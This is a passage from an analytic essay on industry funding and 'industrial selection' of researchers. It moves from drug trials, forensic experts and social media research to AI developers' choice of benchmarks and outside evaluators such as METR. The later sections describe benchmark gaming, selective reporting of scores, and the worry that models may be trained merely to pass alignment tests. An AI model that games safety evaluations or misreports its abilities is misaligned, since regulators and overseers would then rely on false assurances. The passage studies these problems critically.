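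Later papers on particular groups of trials do not all agree with the review. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena and colleagues (2023) found results favouring the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry and 85 of 106 (80%) with mixed funding. By contrast, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports almost no association between industry funding and the size of the treatment effect in cardiovascular trials, but industry had funded 88% of those trials, which left few others for comparison.

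Preclinical research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, shows the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that the 23 studies with only non-industry funding reported effects nearly three times as large as the 15 with some industry money. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if early results overstate the drug's benefits. Sponsorship does not shift results in the same direction in every kind of study, and a company's interest in a result can change as a drug moves from the laboratory to the market.

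In *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* (2019), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues that "industry bias" is a mistaken category, because when industry money damages the integrity of research, it does so through mechanisms that can affect any study, whoever pays for it. The label therefore doesn't identify what went wrong. If the real worry is that companies steer scientists towards some questions and away from others, de Melo-Martín argues, calling this "bias" hides what is objectionable about it and makes a remedy harder to find.

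The first half of this objection is right about the Cochrane figures. A risk ratio of 1.27 describes a pattern but not its cause, and someone who wants to fix the problem needs to know whether to inspect protocols or look for missing trials. That half of the objection is weaker against industrial selection, where the funder's interest is part of the mechanism because it determines which methods grow.

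The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger defends the view that sponsored research goes wrong when researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. In a related reply, Leefmann objects that such claims can be false only relative to a standard of evidence, and the industry had helped to set the standard for the heart drugs. Researchers who complied with it still led their field astray. The fault lay in how the community came to accept the standard, which Leefmann regards as a failure of knowledge as well as of ethics. This seems a good reason to keep the category for harms to a whole community, while following de Melo-Martín's advice to name the mechanism whenever the evidence allows it.

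### The same drugs under different sponsors

The economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, so the results couldn't be explained by companies testing better drugs. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, Wyeth paid for trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All of these trials were randomised and double-blind.

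Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The calculation compares each drug only with itself, in trials against the same rival or placebo:

reported efficacy = sponsorship effect (if the maker is involved) + usual efficacy of this drug in this pairing + adjustments for publication date and rating scale + chance

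Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how the comparison works. In trials that involved its maker, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31% on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without its maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between these two advantages, 14 points.

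Across all the pairs, the maker's involvement raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was 28 percentage points more likely to perform best in its trial. The effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, where the rival drug's maker may have paid, than when she compared industry-funded trials with trials that had no industry sponsor.

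Oostrom found that companies tended to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors. This is selection of drugs and competitors rather than scientists, and the 0.17 figure excludes it by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs.

Non-publication seems to explain much of what remains. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and found that a good result raised the chance of publication much more for a sponsored drug than for an unsponsored one. The sponsorship effect fell by 20% when she added each unpublished trial to the data once. But many more trials are missing from her data. It contained results for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered in advance between 2006 and 2010, which suggests that about four trials exist for every one in her data.

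How much the missing trials matter depends on what they would have shown. If only the observed unpublished trials each stand for four trials, the sponsorship effect falls by about half. If every observed trial stands for four, and the missing ones resemble the unpublished ones, it falls by about 90%. Oostrom treats these as estimates with large margins of error. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require trials to be registered in advance, as one would expect if companies had been withholding bad results.

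Differences in trial design that Oostrom could observe, such as dose, trial length and the patients' age and severity of illness, explained only about 4% of the effect. The confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these differences could still explain a substantial share. Oostrom also could not observe how closely staff monitored patients or how willing patients were to keep taking the drug.

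This is the best available evidence on why sponsored trials look favourable, and it points mainly to non-publication. It does not rule out industrial selection, because Oostrom followed drugs and trials, not individual researchers, and so could not check researchers' records before companies hired them. The comparison was also unlikely to detect the kind of selection that Holman and Bruner describe. Oostrom counted an antidepressant as successful if a patient's depression score fell by at least half, after eight weeks where possible. If a company favoured researchers for their choice of endpoint, as with the heart drugs, the effect would not show up in data that compare every trial on the same endpoint.

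Industrial selection may also be hard to find in psychiatric drug trials. Regulators and journals expect standard rating scales, so researchers have less freedom to choose how they measure success, and a company has fewer differences in method to exploit.

### When chance decides who pays the expert

Courts offer a cleaner way to distinguish influence from selection. In the United States, prosecution and defence lawyers can each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. Earlier studies of real cases found that experts on opposite sides gave the same offenders different scores on the same instruments, and that the scores tended to favour the side that had hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that lawyers might have chosen experts who already leaned their way, or the experts might have shifted their scores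 after being hired.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two by experiment. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four offenders from their case files, using two standard risk-assessment tools. The experts believed the work was real. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence was paying, so the two groups should have had similar views at the start.

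Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts. Selection cannot have caused the gap, because neither side had chosen its experts. In follow-up surveys, the experts often recognised that this kind of bias exists but overlooked their own vulnerability to it.

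The result counts against the idea that funders find sympathetic experts and leave their views unchanged. It does not transfer directly to science, because an expert in court works for one side in a dispute, usually on a single case, while a scientist publishes for colleagues who can challenge her over many years. Murrie and colleagues also found the effect only among "some forensic experts".

Selection happens in court too. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, measured 206 forensic psychologists' attitudes to the death penalty on a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 9 (strongly in favour), and asked which side they had worked or would work for in a capital case.

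| Would accept capital cases from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, or defence and court, only | 18 | 2.04 |
| Prosecution, or prosecution and court, only | 0 | – |
| Court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| All three | 140 | 3.33 |
| None | 42 | 2.69 |

Selection can only explain a bias if experts differ before they are paid, and these experts did, although here they did the selecting themselves. A calculation from Neal's figures suggests that the effect of this difference is small. The prosecution could hire from the 140 who would work for anyone, whose average score was 3.33. The defence could hire from those 140 and the 18 who would refuse the prosecution, with a combined average of 3.18. If each side chose at random, their experts' average attitudes would differ by about 0.15 points, or an eighth of a standard deviation.

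Lawyers do not choose experts at random, and a lawyer who knew an expert's views could produce a much larger gap. Neal did not study how lawyers choose, or whether attitudes to the death penalty affect the assessments. She suggests that the two processes could reinforce each other, since a sympathetic expert may move further toward the lawyer's side once the lawyer explains the case. A company and a scientist who already agree could have the same effect on each other.

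### The price of changing a scientist's direction

A funder that wants more work of a certain kind can pay scientists to change what they do, or it can find scientists who already do it. If changing direction is expensive, selection is the cheaper choice. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated the cost of changing direction from data on the NIH, which sometimes invites applications on topics it wants scientists to study. He concluded that getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of money.

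An earlier version of the paper estimated the cost in dollars. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a small difference in substance, required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies ordinary funding of about $330,000 a year. With the money needed to move one scientist that far, a funder could instead give ordinary funding to four scientists already working on the topic it wanted. The published version's abstract keeps the conclusion but gives no dollar figure.

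Application patterns also support this. Scientists were far more likely to apply when the topic resembled their earlier work, and the amount of money offered mattered much less. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) estimates that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

These results make selection plausible because they show that scientists differ before they are funded and that the differences are costly to change. They don't show that any company exploits this. Myers studied a public funder and measured changes of topic, and a change of method may cost more or less to induce. Some changes, such as cardiologists' move to the quicker suppression test, may need no inducement.

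*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), a later study of calls for research on set topics, compared applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants' research moved closer to the topic of the call, but those who won funding moved no faster than those who did not, so the grant apparently did little to redirect anyone. Either scientists who were already heading towards the topic were more likely to apply, which would be selection, or writing the application gave them ideas that they pursued without the money. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated the two.

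This complicates the test of looking at researchers' work from before they were funded. If scientists adjust their work in the hope of a grant, the prospect of money may have already tilted their earlier papers towards the funder. A convincing test would need to look at papers from before the funder announced what it wanted.

Industrial selection also requires that support lead to more output and influence. Holman (2021), in *What, Me Worry?*, reviews research, mostly by economists and business scholars, on academics who work with companies. These academics tend to publish more than their colleagues, and most of those who work with a company once do so again. Several studies found that working with industry raised output, and one found that a moderate amount of this work improved a researcher's reputation and chances of winning public grants. If so, a company's choice of whom to support may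 influence the decisions of funders with no stake in the result.

The benefits had limits. In one study, academics' productivity fell once industry was involved in more than 30% to 40% of their projects. In another, researchers with very heavy industry involvement lost standing among their peers, who began to see them as industry scientists. Because of these penalties, which Holman and Bruner's simulation leaves out, a real company may do better to spread its money among several sympathetic researchers than to give it all to one.

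Researchers with industry money were also twice as likely to refuse requests for data, methods or materials, and to delay publishing. Holman's main complaint is that most of this literature counts papers and citations, which don't show whether the findings are true. Such counts can show whether industry support is associated with more output, but not whether that output misleads a field.

### Who gets support in social media research?

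The closest look at a whole field is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers looked for years in which each author had received funding from, worked for or collaborated with employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a paper as tied to industry if at least one author had such a link within the three to five years that the journal's rules cover.

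By this definition, 49% of the papers had ties that their authors should have disclosed (uncertainty range 43% to 55%). A reader could have identified only 20% from the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Only 21% of authors had any link that the researchers could find, but they appeared on about half of the papers.

Support was also uneven within that group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted company-years, so an author whom Meta and Google both supported for three years would have six. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the total. With an average of 1.27 company-years per author, that is about ten each for the top 121 authors and 0.3 each for everyone else. Some of this concentration reflects the many authors with no ties, but if the authors with ties had shared the support equally, the top tenth would have held only about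 48%.

The measure counts years of funding rather than dollars, and it misses many of those years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers and found that public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a given company had funded those academics. Industry support is therefore probably more extensive than the measure shows, but it may be less concentrated, because public records are more likely to miss someone with a single grant than someone with ten.

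Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others. Researchers cited them more, and they appeared more often in policy documents, news reports, social media posts and Wikipedia articles. This resembles the extra influence that funded scientists have in Holman and Bruner's simulation. But companies may have chosen researchers who were already prominent, and some of the papers with ties used data that nobody outside the platforms could get. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not know how much of the extra attention came from these factors or from the companies' own publicity.

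Authors with three or more papers in these journals probably had industry ties, and almost all of those with six or more did. Of 80 academics who had served as editors, 34% had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. Assuming that anonymous reviewers resembled the named ones, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with ties. Holman and Bruner's model doesn't include editors or reviewers. If editors and reviewers with industry ties prefer work like their own, they would give favoured methods another advantage, but the study did not test whether they do.

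To look for a tilt in topics, Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped papers that cited similar earlier work. They found five clusters:

| Topic | Industry ties compared with the 49% average |
|---|---|
| Sharing of misinformation | More common |
| Platform dynamics | Less common |
| Mental health | About as expected |
| Social network analysis | About as expected |
| Political behaviour | About as expected |

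The misinformation papers tended to describe experiments on why people share false headlines, which directs attention to users' choices. Research on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves. Misinformation papers received about half as many citations per paper as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar totals. Misinformation also got more public attention overall. A topic can therefore gain prominence through the number of papers, even if other scientists find each paper less useful.

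The study does not show that industry funding caused this tilt. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether industry ties changed what scientists wanted to study or companies supported scientists whose interests already suited them. They also cannot tell whether a high profile attracts industry support or results from it. Another possibility is that companies and academics both turned their attention to misinformation because journalists and politicians were asking about it. The study found a tilt in topics but did not test whether papers with industry ties reached more favourable findings on the same question, so it provides little evidence about method bias.

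Bak-Coleman and colleagues recorded the year of each tie, so someone could check whether tied authors were already writing about people who share false headlines before a company first supported them. If they were, that would be good evidence of selection. But only about one in seven funded years is visible for the editors, so many apparent first ties would have the wrong date. A researcher a company had been paying for years could look like someone who had reached her views without its money.

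## How could an AI developer's choice of benchmarks and evaluators favour some methods?

AI developers often need to show regulators, customers or their own boards that a new model lacks some dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's computers without human help. Their evidence comes from evaluations, which are experiments on the model. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run some evaluations themselves and invite outside groups to run others. Reasonable choices about how to test a model can give very different results.

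Each part of Holman and Bruner's simulation has a counterpart here.

| In the simulation | With the heart drugs | In AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claim | The drug is better than no drug | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Method | Counting extra beats or counting deaths | Which tasks to set, how hard to try to draw out the ability, and what to compare the result with |
| Funding boost | Grants and conference roles | Contracts, early access to models, and publicity in launch documents |
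| Inheritance | Students learn their teacher's test | New evaluators reuse a test because others have published and cited results on it |

Industrial selection can occur only where researchers' methods differ, as they do in AI safety testing. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. A safety score may also rise because a more capable model understands the questions better.

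Evaluators often reuse old benchmarks so that they can compare models. An evaluator who wants to know whether this year's model is safer than last year's needs a test that somebody ran on last year's model. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers borrow designs from earlier studies, so a company that publishes only studies with a favourable design may bias later research that it didn't fund. A benchmark can also spread much faster than a laboratory method, because an evaluator can download it and use it the same day. But benchmarks don't last as long as methods in the simulation, where a scientist keeps hers for life. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them and developers drop it.

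### Two evaluators and one model

Suppose a developer says its model cannot break into business software. Two outside groups check this on similar sets of 100 software flaws. A university group gives the model one hour per flaw, because new models come out constantly and it wants to cover them all. A security firm gives the model ten hours, because real attackers are patient. In each hour of work on a flaw, the model has a 5% chance of succeeding, however long it has already been trying. Its chance of succeeding within h hours is then

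chance of success = 1 − 0.95ʰ

The university group reports a success rate of 5% and the security firm reports 40%. Both are honest and measured correctly. If real attackers would let the model run for 20 hours, the relevant success rate is 64%, so the university group's method bias is −59 percentage points and the firm's is −24.

Suppose each group tests ten models with this same level of ability, and a regulator requires extra safeguards when the average reported rate exceeds 20%. The average is 22.5%, so the safeguards apply. Developers then offer the university group contracts and early access to 20 more models of the same ability. The group now has 30 reports to the firm's 10, the average falls to 14%, and the safeguards no longer apply. If new evaluators copy published tests in proportion to the number of reports, three quarters of them will adopt the university group's one-hour test,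 up from half before.

A competent regulator would see that one test lasted ten times as long as the other, so she would not average the two rates. That difference is easier to spot than one between two cardiologists' ideas of success, but only if the reports give the time limits. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological dangers and found considerable variation in what they disclosed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for such tests, notes that a developer may describe a score as above the human average without saying how expert the humans were.

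The one-hour test might well spread without help from developers. The model stops when it succeeds, so the ten-hour test takes about eight hours per flaw on average. The same computing budget therefore covers about eight times as many one-hour tests as ten-hour tests. The suppression test had a similar advantage in cardiology. If short tests came to dominate AI evaluation, that alone would not show that developers had selected them.

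### Why past scores make selection easy

Holman and Bruner assume that their company has perfect knowledge, which is unrealistic when choosing people but close to realistic when choosing benchmarks. In the example, the gap between the two groups' results is more than six times its standard error after one report from each, so a developer could tell from those published reports which group to support. With a public benchmark, the developer can also run an unreleased model in private and learn its score before deciding whether to mention the benchmark.

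The choice of benchmarks matters most when models have similar scores. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) combines several benchmarks of how models affect people. On the positive criteria, a model called Terra scored slightly higher than one called Luna, but leaving out either of two benchmarks reversed the order. On the negative criteria, Terra kept its advantage whichever single benchmark the researchers left out. Similarly, in Holman and Bruner's simulation, selection has little effect when the options differ greatly.

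Research on new AI techniques offers even more room for choice. *Position* (2026), which criticises loose state-of-the-art claims, cites a demonstration that the choice of datasets alone can make a large fraction of methods look best in class. In its own example, someone who wants a chemistry tutor and picks the model with the best average score across many subjects may get one that is weak at chemistry.

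A high score helps a developer when the test measures a useful ability, such as programming, but usually hurts when it measures a dangerous one. If developers select methods that suit them, they would favour methods that allow more time, tools and attempts when testing useful abilities than when testing dangerous ones. A researcher could check this by comparing what the same developer allows in each kind of test.

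### What developers report and leave out

In launch documents, developers report the results they want readers to see, and the benchmarks they choose change over time. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models had no published score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. These omissions prevent a comparison with Indian models on the two benchmarks where those models have their strongest results.

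Developers may have dropped MMLU for an innocent reason. Several leading models had already scored above 90 on it, and developers moved on to harder tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to the assessment, this explanation holds in many cases, but a developer may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons. Dropping a test that no longer separates the models is neither selection of a method nor selective reporting. It would be selective reporting if developers dropped tests that still separated the models and on which their own had done badly.

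Benchmarks that developers mention attract further research. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) looked for faults in benchmarks, some of which came from a sample of recent papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The researchers took the rest from five launch reports, by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, keeping each benchmark that at least two of the reports named. They assumed that the developers had chosen independently. The choices may not have been independent, because a developer that wants to show its model beats a rival's has to use a test on which the rival has a score.

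This is direct evidence of inheritance, because outside researchers based part of their selection on developers' choices. It is not evidence of bias, because the auditors were looking for errors in these benchmarks, and the extra attention could improve a popular test or end its popularity. A benchmark that no developer mentioned could enter the audit only through the conference sample.

Even within one benchmark, developers have choices that readers cannot see. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. The wording of the instruction given to these models affects their scores. The paper tested each model with many plausible instructions and found that most developers had reported a score above their model's median. If developers had picked instructions at random, only about half the reported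 scores would have been above the median.

This is selective reporting, although the researchers stress that it can be unintentional. A developer may simply publish the result from the instruction that worked best during development. The method has not gained any new users or money.

The choice of comparison can also mislead. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that reported that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, improved models' reasoning. The replicators could not find the improvements. The seven papers had reported far lower scores for the models before this training than other researchers had already published, which made the trained models look better by comparison. This is like testing a drug against too low a dose of its rival, and is a different problem from selecting a method or reporting results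 selectively.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides the best counter-evidence. It puts many benchmarks on a common scale of ability and compares nine that at least one leading developer had reported with ten that none had. If developers tuned their models to the benchmarks they report, or reported only flattering ones, models would look more capable on the first group. The researchers found no statistically significant difference.

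That is evidence against large and general inflation, but nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The comparison also counts a benchmark as reported if even one developer has ever published a score on it. If a test favoured one company's models and disadvantaged another's, it would count as reported for both, and the two effects would partly cancel. The comparison also concerns measures of ability, on which developers want high scores, so it provides little evidence about tests of danger.

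### Leaderboards and paid benchmarks

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and covering 243 models from 42 developers and other providers. They found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

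A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone gives each version's score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores would exceed the true level by about 20 points on average. In practice, the versions probably differed in quality, and testing many to find the best is ordinary product development. The harm comes from selective reporting, because the other 26 scores are hidden and the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use.

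The leaderboard also gave some companies more data than others. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download shared 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that improvement may reflect little more than skill at pleasing the leaderboard's users.

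Unequal access to data resembles the funding boost in Holman and Bruner's simulation, but it went to the companies whose models were being evaluated, not to evaluators with a convenient method. Users judged every model by the same kind of vote, so the unequal access was neither selection of a method nor selective reporting, though it gave large developers an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard, and began the study after noticing that users saw one of its models unusually rarely. They disclose this, and also that Cohere submitted private versions of its own models to measure the benefit.

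*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If readers assume the scores describe a single model, this is selective reporting at best and close to misrepresentation.

The same paper describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. Both kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI then used o3's score on the benchmark to advertise the model's ability. OpenAI had agreed not to train the model on the benchmark, but only verbally.

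FrontierMath is the closest of these cases to industrial selection, because a developer's money helped a method grow and a launch gave it publicity. But it lacks an essential step, choosing a method for its record. OpenAI could not have chosen the benchmark for favouring its models in the past, because the benchmark did not exist yet and had no scores. A developer that commissions a test might instead ask for the kinds of problems its model handles well, which would be design bias. Nothing in this account shows that OpenAI did so, and very hard problems would be an odd choice for a company that only wanted an easy success.

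### An evaluator that criticised its host

A developer that wants outside confirmation has to choose an evaluator as well as a test. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in how tests of advanced models can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, which means they own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money or operations.

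METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out in October 2025, and another review of a sabotage report followed in March 2026. In May, METR examined a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion.

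After METR published a critical review, Anthropic gave it more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Anthropic were selecting for favourable findings. The drug companies, by contrast, cancelled Winkle's contracts after he reported dangerous side effects.

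METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The dispute was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

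METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its results show how much an honest choice of method can affect an estimate.

| Way of measuring the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times |
| The same, using models from all developers | 1.4 times |
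| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Informal staff polls on personal productivity | About 12 times |

The polls measure something different from the rest, because a researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run. But a company that wanted either a low or a high figure could find a defensible analysis that gave one. METR reported the spread and said it would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

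Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could speed up other developers. The redactions did not change how METR worked, so they are not an example of method selection. Removing mainly unwelcome evidence would be selective reporting, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic did that. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

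The episode is good evidence that developers don't admit only evaluators who flatter them. It is weaker evidence against subtler selection, because in both May and November METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. A company might tolerate any amount of criticism from an evaluator whose conclusion it liked. But METR may have agreed simply because the risk was low.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic disliked the finding about speed. Brinsa notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called for the industry to slow down. An outside estimate that the pace of progress had doubled supports that argument. In the heart-drug case, everyone knew which result the manufacturers wanted. In Anthropic's case, a researcher would have to establish which result the company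 wanted for each claim separately, preferably from documents it wrote before seeing the result.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an opinion piece published before the November assessment, is much harsher. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which the companies sell use of their models, and Gyges argues these are as good as money. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

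Most of these objections concern pressure or capacity. An evaluator who fears losing access may soften a conclusion, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. This would be industrial selection only if METR's usual methods already gave more favourable results than those of other qualified evaluators, and Gyges offers no evidence that they did. Social ties could still matter, because a developer that looks for expertise among people it knows may find mostly people who think about risk as it does.

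### A record of the evaluators who were turned away

METR's history shows how Anthropic treated an evaluator it had accepted. To detect selection, a researcher would also need to know which evaluators Anthropic refused, just as nobody could have measured the drug companies' preference for Morganroth by studying Morganroth alone.

Suppose 40 qualified groups ask developers for early access to their models. Before any developer replies, a researcher looks at each group's past tests of other companies' models. Twenty groups are lenient, meaning they have tended to report less danger than their peers did for the same models, and 20 are strict, meaning they have tended to report more. If developers accept 12 lenient groups and 4 strict ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction only about 2% of the time.

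Even if a developer rejected strict groups more often, strictness might not be the reason. Strict groups may run longer tests that need more computing and more access to confidential systems, and a developer could refuse them because of cost or security. A researcher would have to compare groups with similar expertise that had asked for similar access. Results from before a group's first contact with the developer matter most, because an evaluator who hopes for an invitation may soften her later work.

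The record should also show what happens after acceptance, including how much access each evaluator got, whether the developer renewed it after an unfavourable finding, and which tests the developer stopped. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One cancelled check could have many explanations. If developers repeatedly cancelled the checks most likely to embarrass them, the pattern would be visible in a list of planned and completed tests but not in the published reports.

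The main obstacle to detecting bias in a developer's choice of evaluators is small numbers. Anthropic has named three evaluators and says it is in early talks with several other organisations. If it had picked three at random from six candidates, three of them lenient, it would have had a one in twenty chance of picking all the lenient ones. Even the most lopsided choice would be only weak evidence that it favoured lenient evaluators. Combining records from several developers would help, but developers tend to use the same evaluators. METR alone has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and if each company chose it because the others had, their five choices would provide little more evidence than one.

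## How could an AI developer's grants, model access and hiring favour some research agendas?

A developer that pays for outside research has to choose which questions to fund, as well as which methods. Funders often look for agenda fit, meaning how closely a researcher's questions match those the funder wants studied. They can easily judge this fit because applicants describe their questions in proposals and past papers.

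All 20 scientists in Holman and Bruner's simulation ask whether the same drug works, so the company can choose only between methods. Choosing between questions can leave people ignorant about a topic without giving them false beliefs. For example, if a developer pays for research on whether chatbots make people lonely but not on whether they sway elections, readers learn only about loneliness. Favouring some questions can bias a field's beliefs only if the answer to a funded question changes what people think about an unfunded one.

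### How accurate research can distract

Coca-Cola has spent decades funding and publicising research on the health benefits of exercise. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the campaign in 2017 but did not accuse the researchers of fraud or poor work. Freeborn and O'Connor explain in *Industrial Distraction* why such accurate research can still mislead. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, so people who learn about it have less reason to blame soft drinks. Coca-Cola also practised industrial selection by promoting the careers of academics who already favoured its message.

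Their model applies, for example, to a health official who knows that obesity is rising. Before looking at the trend, she was 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does, and she treated the two as independent. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Do sugary drinks lead to obesity? | Does inactivity? | Her starting probability | Chance that obesity rises | Both together |
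|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 24% | 10% | 2.4% |
| No | Yes | 16% | 80% | 12.8% |
| Yes | No | 36% | 80% | 28.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 90% | 21.6% |

The last column adds up to 65.6%, and 50.4 of those points come from rows where sugary drinks are a cause. Once she knows that obesity is rising, her confidence that sugary drinks are a cause should therefore be 50.4 ÷ 65.6, or 77%. Then she reads convincing research showing that inactivity is a cause. Only the two rows with "yes" for inactivity remain, and her confidence that sugary drinks are a cause falls to 21.6 ÷ 34.4, or 63%, an effect philosophers call explaining away.

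If the research had shown that inactivity was not a cause, her confidence that sugary drinks were a cause would have risen to 92%. Before reading it, she should have thought the two results about equally likely, so her confidence afterwards would still have averaged 77%. An honest study of an open question therefore doesn't change her confidence on average. The company biases her beliefs by picking a cause that it already expects to be real. Freeborn and O'Connor add that companies tend to pick causes that the public is not yet thinking about, and that readers hear too much about those causes and too little about the company's product.

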